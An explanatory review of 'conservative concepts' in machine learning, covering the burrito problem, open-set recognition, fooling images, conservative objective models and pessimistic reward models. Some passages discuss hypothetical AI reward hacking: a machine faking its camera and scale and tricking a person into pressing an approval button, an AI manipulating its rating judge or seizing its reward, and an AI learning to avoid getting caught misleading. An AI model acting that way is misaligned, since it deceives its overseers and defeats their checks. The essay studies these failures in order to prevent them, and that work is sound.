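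But it may accept very few known inputs. Suppose the known inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 1, and τ is 0.1. Each example covers at most 3.1 percent of the square, so 16 well-placed examples could cover half of it. In a ten-dimensional cube, covering half takes about two billion examples. Raw pixels don't offer a convenient gap either, since the picture whose label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" differed only minutely from the original. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the internal features of a suitably trained network may provide that gap.

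### Better classifiers and the wrong question

There is some evidence that ordinary training provides useful features. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained classifiers on some of the classes in standard image collections and tested whether the classifiers could recognize images from the remaining classes as unknown. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50 percent. Across methods and collections, AUROC correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on the known classes.

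They then trained a standard classifier for longer and on more varied versions of the images, among other improvements. They also replaced the softmax score with the largest raw score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so with two classes it gives the higher-scoring one 88 percent confidence whether the scores are 12 and 10 or 2 and 0. Images from unknown classes tend to produce weaker activity in the network, and the raw scores preserve that information. With 20 known and 180 unknown classes from the TinyImageNet collection, the AUROC rose from 57.7 to 83.0 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the best specialized method.

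Vaze and colleagues also built harder tests that sorted unknown classes by their similarity to known ones. A classifier trained on 100 bird species had an AUROC of 88.3 percent on dissimilar unknown species and 79.3 percent on similar ones. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 78.7 and 72.8 percent. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, so the number of unknown classes mattered much less than their similarity to known ones.

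Li, Lu and colleagues doubt that this approach can ever be reliable. Some detectors measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign, and others measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input belongs to a known class, and training does not require a network to learn features beyond those that separate its known classes. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because the network had never needed to distinguish them. A standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than chance.

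A classifier can also be uncertain about known images and confident about unknown ones. A photograph that contains several known objects makes a classifier uncertain, even though it comes from the same collection as the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 60 percent for separating such photographs from images of unknown classes. They also tested 14 ImageNet models with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of known images. At those thresholds, detectors based on class scores accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unknown images.

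The paper also considers several possible replies:

- **Larger models.** These do learn richer features. But even DINOv2, a large model trained on images from the internet, left an error of more than 5 percentage points that the paper attributes to features that known and unknown images share.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** A network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.
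- **Training the network to be uncertain about sample outliers.** This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of known classes, which the network should still have recognized.
- **Measuring disagreement among plausible models.** This works less well as the training set grows, because more data about known classes makes the models agree everywhere, including on unknown inputs.

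The paper's claim that some of the error is irreducible is too strong. The paper estimates the best possible performance by training a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, but a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot. Training on the unknown images is, however, an advantage that no real detector has. When a distance-based detector was given similar help by selecting the most useful features, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but the features that worked best for one set of unknown images made the detector worse on others.

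The criticism is therefore consistent with the gains that Vaze and colleagues report. A better classifier often learns features that also reveal new classes, but its training doesn't guarantee this. For a learned concept such as "cat", these methods can exclude large regions far from the examples but may still include dogs, because training never required the network to exclude them.

The tests are also weak evidence of how a detector handles inputs selected to get past it. The unknown images in these later benchmarks are photographs of birds, textures, plants and everyday objects from existing collections, and nobody chose them because a detector accepted them. If a detector wrongly accepts 1 percent of such images, a program that tries 500 of them at random has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that passes, and a program that searches deliberately may need far fewer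 attempts.

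## The burrito problem: proposals for deliberately narrow concepts

A machine that makes things can use a much narrower concept than a program that sorts incoming photographs, because the machine needs only one acceptable design, while the program is of little use if it rejects most photographs. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an online encyclopaedia article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, describes the *burrito problem*, in which such a machine must make a real burrito that people can safely eat. Its users show it five burritos and five other objects. From these it should learn a concept broad enough to include a sixth burrito, which will not match the first five molecule for molecule, but narrow enough to exclude one laced with botulinum toxin.

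### Simple rules and small rules

Yudkowsky explains the idea with numbers. Someone has a category in mind and answers "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is very simple, but it also includes −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is nearly as simple and includes far fewer numbers. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and includes fewer still. The smallest rule is a list of the four approved numbers, which is not simple and includes no new numbers.

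Yudkowsky gives no formula for choosing among them, but an illustrative score shows the trade-off:

score = length of the description + λ × number of cases accepted.

The lowest score wins, and λ sets how much size matters. The table counts whole numbers from 1 to 30 and uses made-up description lengths.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Length | Score at λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
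| Odd | 15 | 1 | **4.0** | 7.0 | 16 | 46 |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | **6.6** | 12 | 30 |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | 7 | 4 | 5.4 | 6.8 | **11** | 25 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 10 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 14 | **22** |

Each rule has the lowest score at some weight λ. "Odd" does when λ is below 1/3, and the bare list does when λ is above 2. These results depend on the assumed lengths and the range of possible cases. If the list had a length of 5 instead of 10, it would have the lowest score at every weight above 0.4, and the rule about primes never would. If the possible cases were the numbers from 1 to 1,000, "odd" would accept 500 of them and score worse than "odd, from 3 to 19" at any weight above about 0.004.

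The choice of rule matters a lot once a machine optimizes. If the machine has to find the largest number in the category, "odd" sets no upper limit, while the other three rules all lead to 19, which a person has already approved.

One early idea for giving an AI good goals was to train it on examples of smiling faces. The standard objection is that a powerful AI might turn all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces, because it could make far more of them than real smiles. A simple but conservative concept might cover only smiles on the faces of real people who are feeling pleasure. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this would be safe, and his own example of a conservative way to produce more smiles is to give people existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. He argues only that the outcome would be closer to the intended one than a universe of molecular smileys,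 and that conservatism might be one component of a safer system.

### Why a list of poisons is not enough

A learner that prefers simple rules has no reason to add "and is not poisonous" unless an example requires it. If its users showed it a burrito containing botulinum toxin, labeled "no", it might exclude botulinum and still accept ricin. If they added a burrito with ricin, it might still accept one with radioactive iodine-131. People would have to think of every poison in advance, along with every other way a burrito could be dangerous.

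Ordinary burritos contain none of these substances, nor any poison that nobody has thought of. A concept that stays close to the approved examples excludes them all, so the positive examples replace much of what would otherwise be an endless list of negative ones. However, such a concept also excludes harmless new ingredients. If none of the five burritos contained avocado, the examples give the learner no more reason to accept avocado than ricin.

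The method also depends on how the machine describes a burrito. Suppose it records the weight of each familiar ingredient to the nearest gram. A lethal dose of botulinum toxin weighs far less than a milligram, so a poisoned burrito could have the same description as an approved one. No boundary based on those weights could separate the two, however narrow.

Photographs have the same weakness. Two burritos can look identical to a camera although only one is safe to eat, so Yudkowsky wants the machine to draw the boundary around its model of what caused the image. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a machine that has to put food in a room. It receives data from a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button when there is food. The machine could produce the expected signals from all three by holding up a printed picture of a sandwich, putting a rock on the scale and tricking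 the person into pressing the button.

They suggest starting from a state of the world, G, in which someone has definitely put a sandwich in the room. The machine summarizes every state S as a short list of features, φ(S), and gives it the score

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

which is highest when the features match those of G. If the machine chooses features that help predict future observations, they should distinguish the sandwich from the picture, because moving the camera would reveal the paper.

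That would not stop a machine from connecting its own inputs to a virtual world that contains a perfect sandwich, since all its later observations would be right. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider letting the features change only slowly. Suppose they can move by at most 1 unit per step, and the machine's state is 5 units from G just before the switch, when it can still look at the empty table. Immediately after the switch, the state is still at least 4 units from G, so it scores poorly. A machine might get around this limit by making the change in many small steps. Taylor and colleagues note that the idea still needs a formal definition and tests.

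### Ordinary ways of making burritos

A terrible plan can still produce a good burrito. Yudkowsky therefore adds *conservative planning*, which favours steps that resemble the way people usually make burritos, or steps in plans they have already approved. The machine would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines that assemble a burrito. In another of his examples, an AI watches human players run around in a computer game and then has to move a box across a room. Under a conservative plan, the AI stays on the ground, as the players did, even if it can fly.

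Conservative planning could provide some protection when another safeguard fails. Suppose a machine has a rule limiting its impact on the world, but a loophole in the rule permits turning all available matter into pink cars. The machine's plan would probably include steps such as taking stars apart for materials. No approved plan resembles this one, so a conservative planner would not carry it out automatically.

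An unusual method may sometimes be better. A nanomachine, for instance, might make the burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen. Yudkowsky suggests that the planner could then flag the unusual step for the user's approval. A system could always make the best plan it can and report any unusual steps, or it could try to avoid them. Reporting them keeps the system more useful, but it relies on a person who can tell whether the proposed nanomachine is safe.

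MIRI's *New paper*, the July 2016 announcement of its research agenda, draws a similar contrast between asking and refusing. In its example, a cooking robot notices that the fridge is nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A system designed to identify ambiguity would recognize that it doesn't know whether cats are food, and ask. A system with conservative concepts would assume that they are not, because a cooking robot does less harm by counting too few things as food than too many. MIRI added that it was unclear how to formalize this kind of reasoning.

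### Screwdrivers and unambiguous cases

Taylor and colleagues explain why neither the simplest concept nor the smallest one would work for their screwdriver factory. The simplest concept that fits the examples may admit the tiny screwdrivers. The smallest concept accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set. The machine cannot copy any of these to the precision of the scans, so it would conclude that it cannot make a screwdriver.

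They also explain why some familiar techniques fall short. In generative adversarial training, one program makes objects while another tries to distinguish them from real examples. The second program may detect differences much finer than the first can control. For example, if the machine cannot obtain the exact shades of paint in the training set, all its screwdrivers will fail the test. A less strict method compares objects only on their important features, which an *autoencoder* can find by learning to compress the examples and reconstruct them. But an autoencoder can also make errors, and an optimizer might find a bizarre object whose compressed description looks ordinary.

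The definition of a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive instances has a counterpart in learning theory. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) studies learners that see only positive examples. The *closure* of those examples is the set of instances accepted by every rule in the hypothesis class that fits them. If the true rule is in the hypothesis class, the closure lies inside the true concept. For burritos, this would mean that everything in the closure is safe, even though the learner has never seen a poisoned one.

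The size of the closure depends on the hypothesis class. In the number game, suppose that every candidate rule accepts the odd numbers between some pair of limits. Any such rule that accepts both 3 and 19 must also accept every odd number between them, so nine numbers are unambiguously positive. Adding rules about primes makes 9 and 15 ambiguous, which leaves seven. If every possible list of numbers is also a candidate, only the four approved numbers remain, and the learner can produce nothing new. The definition replaces an explicit weight on size with a choice of which rules to consider, which is just as hard to make.

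Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, discuss when a class contains a single narrowest rule. They define the least concept consistent with a set of examples as the one that fits them all and lies inside every other concept that does. Boxes, which set a minimum and a maximum for each measurable feature, always have one, which is the smallest box around the positive examples. Straight-line boundaries generally do not, because two lines can both fit the examples while each accepts points that the other rejects. Sharma and Sun quote a theorem from Natarajan that a learner can learn a class from i.i.d. examples without ever producing a rule that has false positives only if the class has a finite VC dimension and every set of labelled examples has a least concept consistent with it.

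The smallest box that contains all the examples may exclude most ordinary burritos. With five example burritos whose features are independent and spread evenly over their normal ranges, the box covers on average two-thirds of the range of each feature. It accepts about 44 percent of ordinary burritos if there are two features, but only about 0.03 percent if there are twenty. A classifier that accepts so few would be useless for inspecting other people's burritos, but a machine that makes burritos could still use the box by aiming for its middle.

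Sharma and Sun mainly study people who change in response to a classifier, but their argument carries over to an optimizer, which moves its designs toward whatever the classifier accepts in much the same way. In their example, a school admits students by test score. Suppose a score of 70 is enough to do well there, but the school sets its cutoff at 65. Students with 60 may then study just enough to reach 65 and be admitted without being ready. If the cutoff is 75, a qualified student with 72 misses it but can study a little more and get in. A cutoff that is too strict therefore does little harm when applicants can improve slightly, while every score accepted by mistake draws more applicants to it.

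They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a learner can succeed by memorizing the approved cases and accepting only those. This works because other applicants can move to a point the learner has already approved. The screwdriver factory can't do this, because it cannot reproduce an approved example exactly. Both methods also assume that the approved examples deserved approval. Sharma and Sun mention a weak student who passes because the questions happen to cover the few topics the student revised. A rule that always accepts its positive examples would accept this student too.

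Taylor and colleagues were not sure that "conservative concepts" are a *natural kind*, a real category between the smallest and the simplest concepts. People might instead merely find certain boundaries sensible, case by case. The scores in the number game give this doubt some support, because every rule scores best at some weight and the examples provide no basis for choosing the right weight.

### Penalizing volume

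One proposal builds the preference for small concepts directly into a classifier's training. It adds a label for "unknown" and measures V, the share of all possible inputs that receive any other label. Training then minimizes

error on the examples + complexity + g(V),

where g converts the share into a penalty of a suitable size. Such a classifier might misclassify an isolated picture of a cat if including it would require a large extension of the "cat" region. As similar pictures arrived, the cost of ignoring them would grow until the boundary expanded.

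V is easy to calculate for a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of simple tests. If an image has a single pixel with a value from 0 to 255, and the tree outputs "dog" for values from 0 to 63 and "unknown" for the rest, V is 25 percent. With more pixels, the calculation only requires adding up the combinations of values that lead to each outcome.

Such a simple count isn't possible for neural networks. There are about 10^7398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem. A circle that just fits inside a square fills 79 percent of it, but a ball that just fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only a quarter of one percent, and in twenty dimensions the share is about one part in 40 million. A million random samples would probably all miss the twenty-dimensional ball, giving an estimated volume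 of zero.

Tiny movements of the boundary also change the volume enormously. In 3,072 dimensions, enlarging a region by 1 percent in every direction multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. A penalty proportional to V would therefore be negligible for most boundaries and overwhelming for others. A penalty on the logarithm of V would be more manageable, but the classifier would still have to estimate V.

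The proposal's most promising option is to compress the images first and measure the volume in the compressed space. Almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outer 5 percent of the radius contains more than 99 percent of the volume. A program could therefore probe inward from outside a region until it reached the surface, and ignore the interior. But the number of probes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and ten positions along each of ten axes make ten billion combinations.

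A small volume in the compressed space also doesn't guarantee a narrow concept in the world. If the compression assigns a poisoned burrito and a safe one the same position, shrinking the region around that position cannot separate them. Taylor and colleagues raised the same difficulty about autoencoders.

### Is a conservative concept anything new?

Several people who commented on the Arbital article thought that Yudkowsky was describing an ordinary classifier with a large penalty for false positives. One of them wrote out the loss as

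100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity.

Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so the description does not explain how to do it. The training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, and may not contain the information needed to resolve the ambiguity.

The number game supports his reply. All four rules classify the seven labelled numbers correctly, so none has a false positive. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million therefore changes nothing, and the complexity term still selects "odd". However, the commenter's formula favours smaller rules if the learner treats every number that nobody has approved as a "no". Among the numbers up to 30, "odd" then has 11 false positives, "odd, from 3 to 19" has 5, the rule about primes has 3 and the bare list has none. The distinctive part of conservatism is therefore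 the presumption that unfamiliar cases are negative, and a designer who makes that presumption can otherwise use familiar methods.

The same commenter expected machine learning researchers to equate anything else in the proposal with ambiguity detection and KWIK learning. The methods overlap, but a KWIK learner asks about an ambiguous burrito, while a learner with a conservative concept can reject it and make a different one.

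Paul Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in his comment on the article. He distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope that the AI will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as they intended, and he felt "hopeless" about that. In the second, a judging process can determine whether something is a burrito if it has enough time, and the AI receives a reward when the process approves. Any AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could then earn a high reward by making only definite burritos, so its designers would not need to do any special work on conservative concepts.

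Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 for a good burrito and −100 for a bad one. An experimental burrito with a 95 percent chance of being good has an expected reward of 0.95 − 5, or about −4. A burrito that is certain to be good has an expected reward of 1, so an AI that maximizes expected reward chooses it without any instruction to be conservative.

Yudkowsky questioned whether such a judge could exist. He thought generalizing cautiously from sample burritos would be much simpler than defining an ideal standard, which might have to cover every poison people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was imagining a rating machine that the AI could not manipulate, either by seizing control of the reward or by using a poison its builders had never heard of.

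Christiano answered that the disagreement depended on how powerful the judge had to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build. But if the judge only had to be somewhat more powerful than the burrito maker, occasional checks could make this practical. A judge that checks 1 percent of burritos can use 50 times as many resources on each one as the maker does, while raising total resource use by only half. He thought a somewhat more powerful judge would probably be enough but was not certain, and he called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

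Christiano's argument shows that the right incentives could produce caution without a separate mechanism, but it assumes that the AI can recognize which burritos are doubtful. If all its past burritos were safe, "definitely a burrito" and some looser concept would have earned the same rewards, so the rewards alone would not determine which concept the AI had learned. Occasional checks are also slow to catch rare errors. If one burrito in 1,000 is poisonous and the judge checks 1 percent of all burritos, the judge will find the first poisonous one after about 100,000 burritos on average, by which time the AI will have made about 100 poisonous ones.

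### A dangerous case inside the boundary

Yudkowsky also worried about loopholes in conservatism itself, since it must have none if people rely on it to stop a powerful optimizer. He thought that the central idea might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but that even a simple, narrow concept might include something dangerous that a strong enough search would find.

The smallest box around safe burritos can also include unsafe ones. Suppose the approved burritos are between 2 and 5 centimetres thick and were heated for 4 to 12 minutes, with the thicker ones taking longer. The smallest box around these examples also includes a burrito that is 5 centimetres thick and was heated for only 4 minutes, so its centre may still be raw. A machine optimizing for large burritos and low energy use would choose that corner. With twenty features, a box has more than a million corners, and five examples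 cannot be near more than a few of them. Here the true concept is not a box, so the realizability assumption behind the closure's guarantee has failed.

Yudkowsky suggests two ways to make the concept safer. The machine could show the user any instance it expects to be unusual before making it, which brings back the usual problems with human checking. Alternatively, the definition of "unusual" could cover any instance that is the only one inside the boundary with some special property the optimizer is searching for. The undercooked burrito, for example, might be the only accepted one of its size with such a low energy bill. One difficulty is that every burrito the machine plans is special in at least one way, because it is the one the machine planned.

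### Vetoes and shifting concepts

These ideas have attracted little direct follow-up. The AI Alignment Forum's *Conservatism (AI)* page lists only seven posts on the subject, none of them recent. Three are by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who applies conservatism to an AI's whole plan.

In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Byrnes considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns in roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. Such a system builds each plan from many familiar pieces, each with its own predicted reward, and it can be more or less cautious in how it combines these predictions into a single number for the plan. Suppose a new burrito recipe has the predictions 9 for a quick meal, 6 for a low price and −6 for a filling that has made people ill. The mean is 3 and the lowest is −6. If doing nothing counts as 0, a system that uses the mean adopts the recipe,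 while one that uses the lowest prediction rejects it, as it would any plan with a piece predicted below 0.

Byrnes proposes that "do nothing" should always be acceptable when every plan looks bad. He also considers pausing a system when its predictions conflict strongly, so that its operators can examine both and decide which should prevail. The threshold is hard to set, because a system that ignores too many doubts may miss an important one, while a system that treats slight doubts as vetoes may never act, and its developers will be tempted to make it less cautious until it becomes useful.

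A veto may also fail to block a danger that is completely new. A poison that the AI has never encountered may have no bad associations, so nothing in the plan would trigger the veto. A narrow concept would still exclude the poison, because none of the approved burritos contained it.

In 2025 Byrnes returned to the problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* and questioned whether the concept people want is generally simpler than the nearby ones they don't want. His example is "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an AI to learn the second first, because it is more directly connected to visible reactions such as annoyance. Techniques that favour simple concepts would not help here, but a preference for small concepts might. Nearly every honest action avoids getting caught, but so do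 many dishonest ones, so "don't be misleading" allows fewer actions. A learner would still need some way to measure that difference.

Byrnes is also concerned that concepts such as "human flourishing" are bundles of associations that change as an AI learns. New technology may create situations that fit some of these associations very well and others badly. A person can keep thinking about such a case and consult an innate moral sense. Byrnes does not know what an AI would do, but it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing until other systems outcompeted it. He also believes that only an AI able to carry out unfamiliar strategies could stop a rogue AI that did not restrict itself to familiar ones. That is a serious objection to relying on conservative systems for defence, but it matters less for a machine with a limited task such as making a burrito.

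Language models can already give sensible opinions about whether strange science-fiction scenarios are good for people, which might suggest that they have overcome part of this problem. Byrnes replies that such scenarios are not really new to them, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects the future to contain things as unfamiliar to these models as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

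A participant in *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether different minds would naturally arrive at the concept "good", is more optimistic. The participant thinks that, as of 2025–2026, the most efficient way for an AI to become strategically capable involves learning basically all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them, and that this makes alignment much easier than they once believed. If so, a capable burrito maker will understand "safe to eat" without special training. But it will also understand "looks safe to the inspector", and its designers will still have to make sure it aims for the first.

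## What happens when an optimizer searches inside a learned boundary

The burrito maker is imaginary, but researchers can easily reproduce its central step on a computer. They train a model to recognize or score something, use a program to search for inputs that maximize the model's output, and look at what the program finds.

### Images with the right label and no object

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran this search with an evolutionary algorithm. It changes an image at random and keeps the new version if the network's confidence in any class is higher than for the best image so far in that class. With a network that recognized handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like static to a person but that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence.

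AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool when each pixel varied independently. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only about 22 percent, although for 45 classes the search found an image with at least 99 percent confidence. The researchers then switched to a method that draws regular patterns, and the median reached 88 percent after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs. One "baseball" was red stitching on a white background, and one "remote control" was a grid of buttons. People had made recognizable pictures with the same drawing method, but the search only had to produce features that separate baseballs from the other 999 classes, and the stitching was sufficient for that.

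Adding the fooling images to the training data as negative examples did not solve the problem for digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99 percent confidence. For photographs, one round cut the median confidence from 88 to 12 percent, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same drawing method into the "fooling" class. It had apparently learned to detect the drawing style. Similarly, a burrito classifier might learn to exclude burritos containing botulinum but still accept ones containing ricin.

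When the search used the average confidence of three networks with different designs, after 4,000 generations it had still found images with an average of at least 90 percent for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that part of the problem comes from how common networks are built. A network of ReLU units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and in each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, each score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-rising score keeps pulling further ahead of the others.

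The dog that the fruit classifier labelled a melon is the one-dimensional case. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two class scores change identically in the outermost regions. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Rescaling the confidence scores by a fixed factor doesn't help, because the gap between class scores eventually grows large enough to offset it.

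Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid this. In these networks, each training example contributes to the scores by an amount that fades with distance, so all classes become equally likely far from the data. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance required. With ten classes and plausible settings, the network might give every class between 9 and 11 percent confidence at any input more than 2.7 units from all the training examples.

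Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to have low confidence on random noise. In a stronger version, a search first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence, and training then lowers its confidence on the altered images. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10 percent is the minimum.

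| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by a search | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

An optimizer searching near noise can still find inputs that get high confidence from a network trained on noise, even though that training seems to work when nothing is searching. Training against the search holds up much better, even though the test search ran for 200 steps and the training search for only 40. Neither method made the network less confident about photographs from the related collection. If inputs can exceed the normal brightness range, even the best-protected network reaches 99.9 percent confidence on noise, though this takes a median of 45 times the usual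 brightness, compared with 8 times for the ordinary network.

### Classifiers that produce recognizable objects

Hein and colleagues lowered confidence on inputs that are not objects at all. Adversarial training, an older method, concentrates on the neighbourhood of real examples. It replaces the loss on each training image x with the worst loss within a small distance ε:

max L(x + δ, y), for all changes δ of size at most ε.

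The network then cannot rely on details that a tiny change would erase. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers this way and then maximized their class scores. Maximizing the score for a dog or a bird now produced a picture that people could recognize as one. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and turned rough sketches into realistic images. The ImageNet classifier classified only about 45 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how it behaves when something maximizes its output.

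The protection extended well beyond the changes used in training. The training radius was 3 and the search radius was 40. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 3 allows a typical change of about 0.8 percent of the range per value, and a radius of 40 allows about 10 percent. But the starting image and the limit on the radius both helped the search. It started from a blurry random image with the average colours and layout of the target class, rather than from a blank image or static, and it could not go beyond the radius of 40.

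The quality of the images was hard to measure because two measures gave conflicting results. The Inception Score uses another classifier to assess how varied and recognizable images are. The ImageNet pictures scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, but below the 332 of real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On this measure the ImageNet pictures scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer from one classifier to another. The classifier behind the Inception Score may therefore share some of the errors that the search exploited.

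Adversarial training also can't teach a classifier a distinction that its task doesn't require. When the researchers trained a robust classifier on only horses and zebras, it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and attempts to use it to turn images of zebras into images of horses failed. Blue sky is a large, visible feature that survives small changes to the pixels, so a classifier can rely on it and still be robust to those changes. Similarly, the tank classifier in the old parable could have been perfectly robust in this sense while classifying images by their brightness.

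### Training a score to be pessimistic where the search will go

A machine that designs things usually maximizes a predicted measurement, such as the strength of a material, instead of a class score. In *offline model-based optimization*, it has a fixed set of past designs with their measured scores and cannot test new ones during the search. An ordinary model of those scores will predict scores that are too high for some unfamiliar designs, and the search will favor those designs.

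Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the model to give low scores to the designs that a search would otherwise exploit. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take a design from the data and change it in 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises the model's predicted score.
2. Adjust the model to lower its prediction for the resulting design.
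3. Raise its predictions for the designs in the data by the same weight, so that the model does not simply underestimate everything.
4. Fit the measured scores as usual.

If f(x) is the predicted score and y the measured one, training minimizes

½ · average of (f(x) − y)² over the data + α · (average f over designs the search reaches − average f over the data).

The weight α works like λ in the number game. If it is too small, the model still overestimates strange designs, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the data. The algorithm adjusts α automatically to limit the difference in parentheses. For designs described by continuous numbers, the limit allows the designs that the search reaches to score on average at most half a standard deviation above those in the data. To find a new design, the machine starts from the best known one and takes the same 50 steps.

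This approach comes closest to a working conservative concept because the search itself finds the inputs that the model overrates, so nobody has to list the poisons. However, the penalty applies to whatever the search reaches, good or bad, so it lowers the score of harmless avocado along with that of ricin unless the data support a high score for avocado.

Trabucco and colleagues tested their conservative models on seven tasks from Design-Bench, including designing superconductors, robot bodies, proteins and DNA sequences. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one. Conservative models had the highest average score across the tasks, 0.985 on a normalized scale compared with 0.852 for the runner-up, and were best or statistically tied for best on four of the seven.

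The best of 128 designs is a suitable measure for a laboratory that can test all 128. The median says more about what happens if nobody tests them. These are the results for the four tasks with continuous designs:

| Task | Best design in the data | Median with an ordinary model | Median with a conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Four-legged "Ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
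| "D'Kitty" robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

On the three robot tasks, the ordinary model led the search to designs far worse than the best known one, and conservative training prevented much of the damage. But on three of the four tasks, the median design from the conservative model was still worse than the best design in its training data. On superconductors, the ordinary model did better than the conservative one. *Design-Bench* (2022), the benchmark paper, also found simple methods such as plain gradient ascent surprisingly competitive, and concluded that the field needed more careful tuning and standardization.

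The length of the search mattered too. With an ordinary model, true performance rose for a while and then fell as the search continued, and a designer who cannot test anything cannot know when to stop. Performance was much more stable with a conservative model.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and under several assumptions about the network and the true scores, the predicted scores of the designs the search reaches are on average no higher than their true scores. Individual designs can still be overestimated. The result covers only designs that can be reached within the 50 steps used in training, so the final search stops after 50 steps.

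Recent papers still use the method as a point of comparison, for instance *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026). The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) lists realistic benchmarks and better estimates of model uncertainty among the areas that need more work.

### Pessimistic reward models

Training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involves a similar search. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. In *over-optimization*, the predicted reward keeps rising while the responses get worse.

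Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by using five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A strange response could exploit a flaw in one of the five models.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
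|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strange | 2, 2, 3, 2, 11 | 4 | 2 | −2.2 |

The strange response scores higher under the mean, but the ordinary one scores higher under both pessimistic rules. If all five models gave the strange response 11, it would score higher under every rule.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every response would have been expensive. The gold model labeled the better response in each training pair and later judged the results. In some experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

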